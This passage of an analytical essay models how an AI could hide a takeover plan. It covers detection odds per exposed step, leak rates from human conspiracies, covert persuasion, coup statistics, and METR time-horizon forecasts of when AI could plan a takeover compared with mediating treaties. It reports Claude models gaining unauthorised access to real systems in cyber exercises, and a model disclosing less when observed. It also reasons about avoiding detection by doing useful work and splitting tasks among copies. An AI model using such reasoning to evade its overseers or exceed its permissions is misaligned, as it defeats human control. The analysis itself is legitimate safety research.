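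Detection risk could also deter an AI from starting. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's account, the AI valued success at 100 and failure at 0, and would try only if its chance of success was above 80%. If each exposed step carried a 1% risk of detection, the AI would start only if its plan had at most 22 such steps, even if nothing else could go wrong. If people would respond so harshly that the AI valued failure at −100, it would need a chance above 90%, which limits the plan to ten exposed steps.

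### How long people keep secrets

Human conspiracies give a rough idea of how quickly secrets come out. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, models a secret shared by *N* people, any of whom can expose it on purpose or by accident. If each has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is

1 − e<sup>−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>]</sup>

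Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals. The first was the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which put innocent people in prison.

| Case | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated chance of a leak, per person per year |
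|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The estimated leak rates are deliberately low. For example, Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people probably knew about the programme, and a larger head count lowers the estimated rate per person. At the lowest rate, about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% chance of exposure, and 125 could keep one for a century. About 4,200 people could keep the invented three-year takeover secret with the same chance of exposure at the lowest rate, but only about 70 could at the FBI's rate.

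One clear fault in the 2016 version of the model is that the chance that a secret has come out can fall as the people who know it die. In an example with 5,000 people, the chance peaks at 38% after 29 years and then declines, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes's later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* fixes this by adding up the risk over time.

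The choice of cases is harder to fix. All three conspiracies came to light, and the ones nobody discovered may have leaked less. Grimes accepts that this could bias the estimates but thinks the generous head counts more than make up for it. A single leak rate is doubtful anyway, because the rates for these three differ by a factor of 60. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* draws on the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if insiders would lose little and gain much by exposing it, but many conspiracies don't meet that condition.

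The rates also don't carry over directly to AI. People leak secrets out of conscience or carelessness, but an AI might need few human helpers, and they might not know what they were helping with. Copies of an AI that share its goals may have no reason to give it away, although if one copy would confess under questioning, the others probably would too. Grimes's model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which may be the greater danger to an AI whose developers keep records of its work. Grimes thinks conspiracies that stay secret do so mainly because few people know about them, rather than because those people are unusually discreet, and this is the result most likely to apply to AI.

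### What secrecy costs in effectiveness

An AI that hides its purpose may also be worse at achieving it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

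Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation with a chatbot shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so many people may have heard only a few arguments, whereas the open conversation was devoted to the subject. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. But the waiting is partly a result of secrecy, because a chatbot that kept raising the same policy for no reason would soon look suspicious. The experiment is therefore good evidence that covert persuasion is slow, but much weaker evidence that hiding the speaker's purpose makes an argument less persuasive.

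An AI that hides its intent to persuade may make each argument more persuasive but get far fewer chances to argue. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 60 positions on British policy, chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. Chatbots persuaded people less after a notice disclosed their intent to persuade.

A mediator has less of a dilemma. Both governments have asked to hear its proposals, so it can discuss the river for as long as they will listen. They know it wants them to agree and may discount what it says for that reason, but it isn't trying to win either one over to the other's side.

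*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a similar gap. AI has been persuasive in studies, including one where it moved people's views about five points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, but Tadepalli sees no evidence of comparable persuasion outside them. That is some reason to doubt that AI can already influence large numbers of people covertly, though successful covert persuasion would also leave little evidence.

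### When secrecy matters less

The detection formula assumes that every exposed step is equally risky, that the risks are independent, and that discovery ends the plan. Relaxing any of these assumptions can make a secret plan much more likely to work.

Much of a takeover might consist of ordinary work, such as giving sound advice, that people don't investigate every time. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in online discussions over four months. The accounts inferred people's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and tailored the comments to them. Some claimed professional expertise or personal trauma. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended.

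If each comment had carried an independent 1% risk of exposing the experiment, the experiment would have had about a one in 3.5 million chance of lasting that long. The real risk per comment was almost certainly far lower, presumably because each looked like any other. But posting comments is far from gaining power over humanity, and taking control of weapons would be much harder to pass off as routine, at least until people routinely hand that control to AI.

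Detections also tend to come together. Suppose people are equally likely to be watching closely, with a 5% chance of detecting each exposed step, or barely watching, with a 0.1% chance. A plan with 100 exposed steps then stays hidden 46% of the time. Applying the average risk of 2.55% to every step would give only 8%. Most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone is watching closely, so adding or removing a few steps changes little. This correlation helps a secret planner, but another kind hurts it, because people who discover one suspicious step look harder for the rest.

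People who notice a problem may not act on it. According to Grimes, the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters between 1992 and 1997 about problems with the bureau's forensic tests to his superiors, who ignored them. In the Tuskegee case, people raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, but the scandal didn't break until 1972. If people notice 1% of exposed steps and act on a quarter of what they notice, a plan with 100 exposed steps gets through 78% of the time, compared with 37% if they act on everything they notice. Christiano worries about businesses failing in this way, by retraining the AI and moving on when they discover tampering.

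A planner that is strong or fast enough needs secrecy only for a short time. Coup plotters, for example, have to hide until they act, but after that everyone can see what they are doing. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. About half of them (227) still succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days.

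The coup figures exaggerate a plotter's chances because they include only attempts that reached the open stage. If governments uncover half of all plots before then, only about a quarter of plots succeed. Coup plotters also take over a working state and can hope that soldiers and officials will obey whoever is in charge. An AI might not get that obedience, and holding power for a week is much easier than making it impossible for humans ever to take power back. Still, the figures show that discovery can come too late to stop a takeover. An AI much stronger than its opponents could act openly even earlier, and the gradual scenarios described above need no secrecy.

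A takeover that needs many conspicuous steps is therefore much harder to keep secret than one that needs only a few. An AI that understood this would have reason to avoid elaborate conspiracies and, like the opportunist described earlier, do useful work until it was strong enough that detection no longer mattered.

### Incidents that AI systems did not try to hide

Recent incidents give some idea of how quickly people notice AI systems misbehaving. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed four incidents during cybersecurity exercises in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In each run, a single copy of a model worked actively for between about 10 and 34 hours.

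Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. That search missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

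Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in these incidents, and that the company found no coordination between copies or goals beyond the assigned task. It did find recklessness and a tendency to explain away signs that the systems were real. The incidents therefore can't show how well a model would hide its actions if it tried. But one of them went unrecognised for about seven months without any effort to hide it, so the risk of detection can be low simply because nobody is looking in the right place.

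The same incident shows that a step can still be discovered long after an AI has taken it. Suppose a record of an incriminating step survives, and investigators have a 10% chance of finding it each month. The step then has a 48% chance of staying undiscovered for seven months, but only an 8% chance of staying undiscovered for two years. A slow plan gives investigators more time to find its early steps, even if each looked harmless when the AI took it. A plan that finishes within weeks largely avoids this problem.

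Detection was much quicker in another case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a similar exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of those runs. Forty-three runs are few enough for testers to examine closely, which nobody can do with 481 million. Anthropic can use AI to read most of its records, but when it tried several automatic monitors on its own incidents, one monitor missed the most serious incident.

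One finding hints that a model can know more than it discloses. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its answers were inconsistent, so this is weak evidence of deliberate concealment. Anthropic also says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

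Broader reviews of the evidence are just as tentative. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They asked whether each study measured the right ability, covered enough of it and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. An AI with a secret plan would need strategic deception, which they rated "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the ability but has serious weaknesses. The rating is not an estimate of probability. Such an AI would also need situational awareness, and the evidence leaned slightly against the systems having it.

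No study in the review gave strong evidence that the same behaviour would occur in real use. For the most dangerous abilities, Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers may never be able to get such evidence responsibly. They also warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents or recover from them. The lack of known secret plots is therefore only mildly reassuring. The models they assessed are also now well behind the best ones.

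### Secrets in negotiation

Mediators also keep secrets. In the river dispute, the mediator may know each government's reservation price, the worst terms it would accept, and must keep it from the other side. Governments also use back channels, talks they keep secret from the public and sometimes from most of their own officials. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organisation negotiated secretly in Norway in 1993, then signed the resulting agreement publicly in Washington that September.

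Mediation therefore carries some risk of detection, although the simple argument for a long lead assumes it carries none. The risk is usually much smaller than in seizing power. If 20 people take part in a back channel for a year, Grimes's model puts the chance of exposure at about one in 200, even at the FBI's leak rate. The true risk is higher because journalists look hard for such talks. A leak may embarrass both governments and force them to harden their positions in public, but the talks can sometimes resume in the open.

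A mediator's secrecy also mostly ends once the parties settle, because they have to know the terms to carry them out, and inspectors have to know what to inspect. Reservation prices may stay sensitive until the next renewal, but both governments want the mediator to keep them secret. An AI planning a takeover has to hide its plan from the people whose cooperation it needs. A mediator with hidden aims would likewise have to conceal them through every treaty it helped to write.

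## How long a lead for bargaining would last

If takeover needs a longer planning horizon than bargaining, AI mediators would come first, but their lead would last only until AI could plan far enough ahead for a takeover. Treaties are slow by comparison. New START alone gave each side seven years to make its arms reductions.

METR's time horizons are the natural place to start because they measure the length of tasks AI can do and how fast that length is growing.

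### What a time horizon measures

To estimate how long a task takes, METR usually pays several professionals to attempt it and calculates the geometric mean of the successful times. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but, like new hires, don't know the project. Someone who already worked on it would probably finish sooner. An AI agent then attempts the task six times, and a program scores the attempts.

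A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the AI can do, not how long it can work unattended. AI agents typically finish such tasks several times faster than people.

An AI may succeed every time at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time at others. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a task should all have ended the same way about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. An AI with an even chance of settling a dispute might therefore settle some kinds every time and others never, and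 asking it to try again would often not help.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each must be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. A long task, as METR defines it, is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair exposes another fault.

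### The latest results

Using its Time Horizon 1.1 tests, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which it rounds to seven months. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The evidence about long tasks was thin, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

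In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

On 20 November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the figures for how long people take on the new tests are still estimates.

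### From a doubling time to a lead

Suppose AI's horizon is *H* today and doubles every *D* months. After *t* months it will be *H* × 2<sup>*t*/*D*</sup>, so it will reach a task of length *L* after *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*L*/*H*) months. The lead is the time at which it reaches the takeover's length minus the time at which it reaches the settlement's. Today's horizon cancels out, which leaves

lead = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(takeover length ÷ settlement length)

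Both lengths have to be assumed. If a settlement takes one work-month and a takeover takes one work-year, the takeover is 12 times as long, which is about 3.6 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lead is 13 months. If the takeover instead took 100 work-years, it would be 1,200 times as long as the settlement, but that is only 10.2 doublings, or 37 months. At the older doubling time of seven months, the two leads would be 25 and 72 months.

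A longer takeover adds little protection because the lead grows only with the logarithm of the takeover's length. A takeover ten times as long adds 3.3 doublings to the lead, or about a year at the current pace.

Comparing the river treaty with the invented takeover gives a much shorter lead, and which one is ahead depends on how length is measured. The treaty takes 18,000 hours of total working time and the takeover 8,000, so the formula puts the takeover four months ahead. But five mediators share the work on the treaty, and METR's definition fits better with counting only work that must be done in sequence. Counted that way, the treaty takes 3,600 hours and is four months ahead of the takeover.

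Even a work-year may be too long an estimate of the horizon needed for takeover. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay that is sceptical of such extrapolation, mentions METR's suggestion that an AI might need a one-month horizon to harm society catastrophically. Catastrophic harm isn't the same as takeover, but if a one-month horizon were enough for both, and a settlement also required one month, bargaining would have no lead.

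The formula gives the length of the lead, but not when it starts. If GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon for software also applied to bargaining and takeover, AI would reach the one-month horizon needed for a settlement around June 2027 and the one-year horizon needed for a takeover around July 2028.

### Demanding more reliability for takeover

In these figures, an even chance of success counts as enough for both tasks, but an AI with a lot to lose might not attempt a takeover unless it was almost certain to succeed.

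If the AI insists on a 99% chance of a successful takeover and the hazard rate is constant, its 50% horizon must be about 70 times as long as the takeover itself. That takes another 6.1 doublings. Under the falling hazard rate that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, with *k* at 0.6, the ratio is about 1,160, which takes 10.2 extra doublings instead of 6.1. The table assumes that the settlement takes one work-month and needs only an even chance of success.

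| Takeover length | Required chance of success | Lead if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lead if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 50% | 13 months | 25 months |
| 1 work-year | 99%, constant hazard | 35 months | 68 months |
| 1 work-year | 99%, falling hazard | 50 months | 96 months |
| 100 work-years | 50% | 37 months | 72 months |
| 100 work-years | 99%, constant hazard | 59 months | 114 months |
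| 100 work-years | 99%, falling hazard | 73 months | 143 months |

At the current pace, requiring a 99% chance of success adds 22 to 37 months, which is more than the entire lead that comes from a takeover taking a year. But the extra time depends on how cautious the AI is. The AI in the earlier example would attempt a takeover if its chance of success was above 80%, which adds only six months if the hazard rate is constant.

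The calculation also assumes that the 99% length grows as fast as the 50% length. METR expects this because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. But that similarity is partly a product of the method, since METR estimates both horizons from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. METR acknowledges that the 80% figure is therefore not fully independent, and that better results on very hard tasks can even lower it. If AI companies concentrated on reliability, the 99% length could grow faster than the 50% length, and the extra protection would shrink.

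### How firm is the trend?

Two reanalyses from October and November 2026 leave the exponential growth standing but cast doubt on other parts of the calculation.

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may be based on only a few people and excludes failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for these problems in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But including failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

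At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 would change the date at which AI reaches any given length by about four months. It would move the dates for settlement and takeover by the same amount, so the lead would stay the same. An error in the doubling time would change the lead, but a 10% error would change a 13-month lead by little more than a month. METR's stronger professionals may have done the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

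Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis raises a more serious problem for the lead. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty varies with length from results on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

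The longest tasks in those data take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer ones may not follow the same relationship. The assumed settlement and takeover are both much longer than that. If going from a work-month to a work-year were half as hard as the formula assumes, the lead would fall from 13 months to about six and a half. If it were harder than the formula assumes, the lead would grow.

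Extrapolating over time is risky too. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's earlier results. All four matched those results equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

The pace of AI progress could also change while the lead is running out. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In that assessment, METR found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in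 October 2026* (2026).

Acceleration shortens long leads the most. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 13-month lead shrinks to 11 months and the 37-month lead shrinks to 24.

### Dividing the work among copies

The formula treats a takeover of 100 work-years as a single task, but an AI could run many copies of itself. Cotra argues that the longer a project is, the easier it is to divide. Several people can't split up an hour of fixing one bug, because each step depends on the one before. With some planning they can split up a month's work, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. Once AI can consistently do tasks that take about 80 hours, some copies might manage a project of any size by assigning pieces to the rest.

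Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that understanding might take two months.

If Cotra is right, the relevant length is how long the longest indivisible piece takes, including the work of dividing the project. Suppose the longest such piece of the 100-work-year takeover takes two work-months. That is one doubling beyond the one-month settlement, so the lead falls from 37 months to less than four.

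The work of reaching a settlement might also be divisible among copies of an AI, which would make AI mediators possible sooner. One copy could study the river's flow while another drafted the inspection clauses. But a mediator's central task, finding terms that satisfy both governments on every issue at once, is hard to divide.

The need for secrecy makes it less attractive for an AI to divide the work of a takeover among copies. The copies need instructions and records to work from, and people might read them. If the AI kept fewer records to avoid this, each copy would find it harder to pick up where another had stopped. Division therefore probably shortens the lead by less than in the example. How much less depends on how closely people watch what the copies write to one another.

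### Bargaining may lag behind software

The formula also uses one horizon for everything. METR expects AI's horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, even if all of them grow exponentially. It warns that most jobs, unlike its own tasks, involve other people and have no simple measure of success. AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

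The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to establish a doubling time.

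The likely cause is a shortage of quick, checkable feedback to train on, which is as much a problem for choosing a research direction as for judging whether a treaty will last.

Coding agents perform very unevenly even in AI research, which is close to the work in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how these agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

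In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared these internal results with METR's trend. At 80% success, the trend predicted a horizon 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

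The comparison is indirect, because Naam inferred the predicted horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability. The gap would also look smaller at 50% success. Faisal gives OpenAI's 80% horizon as an adjusted 16 minutes, but OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably a couple of hours or more. Still, Naam's results are a good reason to expect AI to do worse in real negotiations than METR's headline figures suggest.

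The lead can disappear if AI's progress in bargaining lags behind its progress in software and its progress in takeover doesn't. If AI's horizon for bargaining is a tenth of its horizon for the work that takeover requires, this delays bargaining by 3.3 doublings, or 12 months, and reduces the 13-month lead to one month. If the bargaining horizon is a hundredth as long, AI can carry out the takeover 11 months before it can craft the settlement.

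Different growth rates have a similar effect. Suppose AI starts with a horizon of one work-week for both tasks, and its horizon doubles every seven months for bargaining but every 3.6 months for takeover. It would reach the one-month settlement after 14 months and the one-year takeover after 20, so the lead would be six months instead of 13.

An AI's ability to seize power may also lag behind its ability to write software, perhaps by more than its bargaining ability does, since it can't practise the final seizure. But an AI that could gain power mainly by writing code and breaking into computers would be using some of its strongest skills. A mediator learns quickly whether the parties will sign but very slowly whether they will comply, so a lead in reaching agreements seems more likely than a lead in making agreements that last.

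AI judgment may not keep lagging either. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth doing. One of its measures grew slowly until December 2025 and faster after that, though another showed no significant change in pace. Choosing experiments is very different from choosing terms for a treaty, but the result is a reason not to assume that a weakness in judgment is permanent.

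### Measurements the formula needs

METR's tests don't give a settlement length, a takeover length or a doubling time for either task. The negotiation experiments described earlier measure deals, profits and whether trade targets were met, but not how an AI's success varies with the time a skilled human mediator would need to settle the same dispute.

To fill that gap, researchers could time experienced mediators on disputes of increasing size and give the same disputes to successive AI models. They would need to score each settlement separately on whether the parties accepted it and whether it held, because the two measures might give very different horizons and doubling times.

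Strategic planning needs a separate test, because a long software task has no opponent who adapts. Researchers could have an AI run a simulated company or government against capable rivals, with runs of different lengths and important results that arrive late. They could also vary how much the AI may divide the work among copies, which would help show whether total working time or the longest indivisible piece better predicts success. Such a test would measure much of the planning that the first view of takeover assumes, without requiring the AI to seize power.

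Waiting for real treaties to succeed or fail would be too slow. If the trend of doubling every 3.6 months continued, there would be almost 17 doublings in five years, and the model that wrote a treaty would be long out of date before anyone knew whether the treaty had worked. Researchers could instead use past disputes with known outcomes, but they would have to choose obscure ones or disguise the famous ones, since the AI may have read how those ended.
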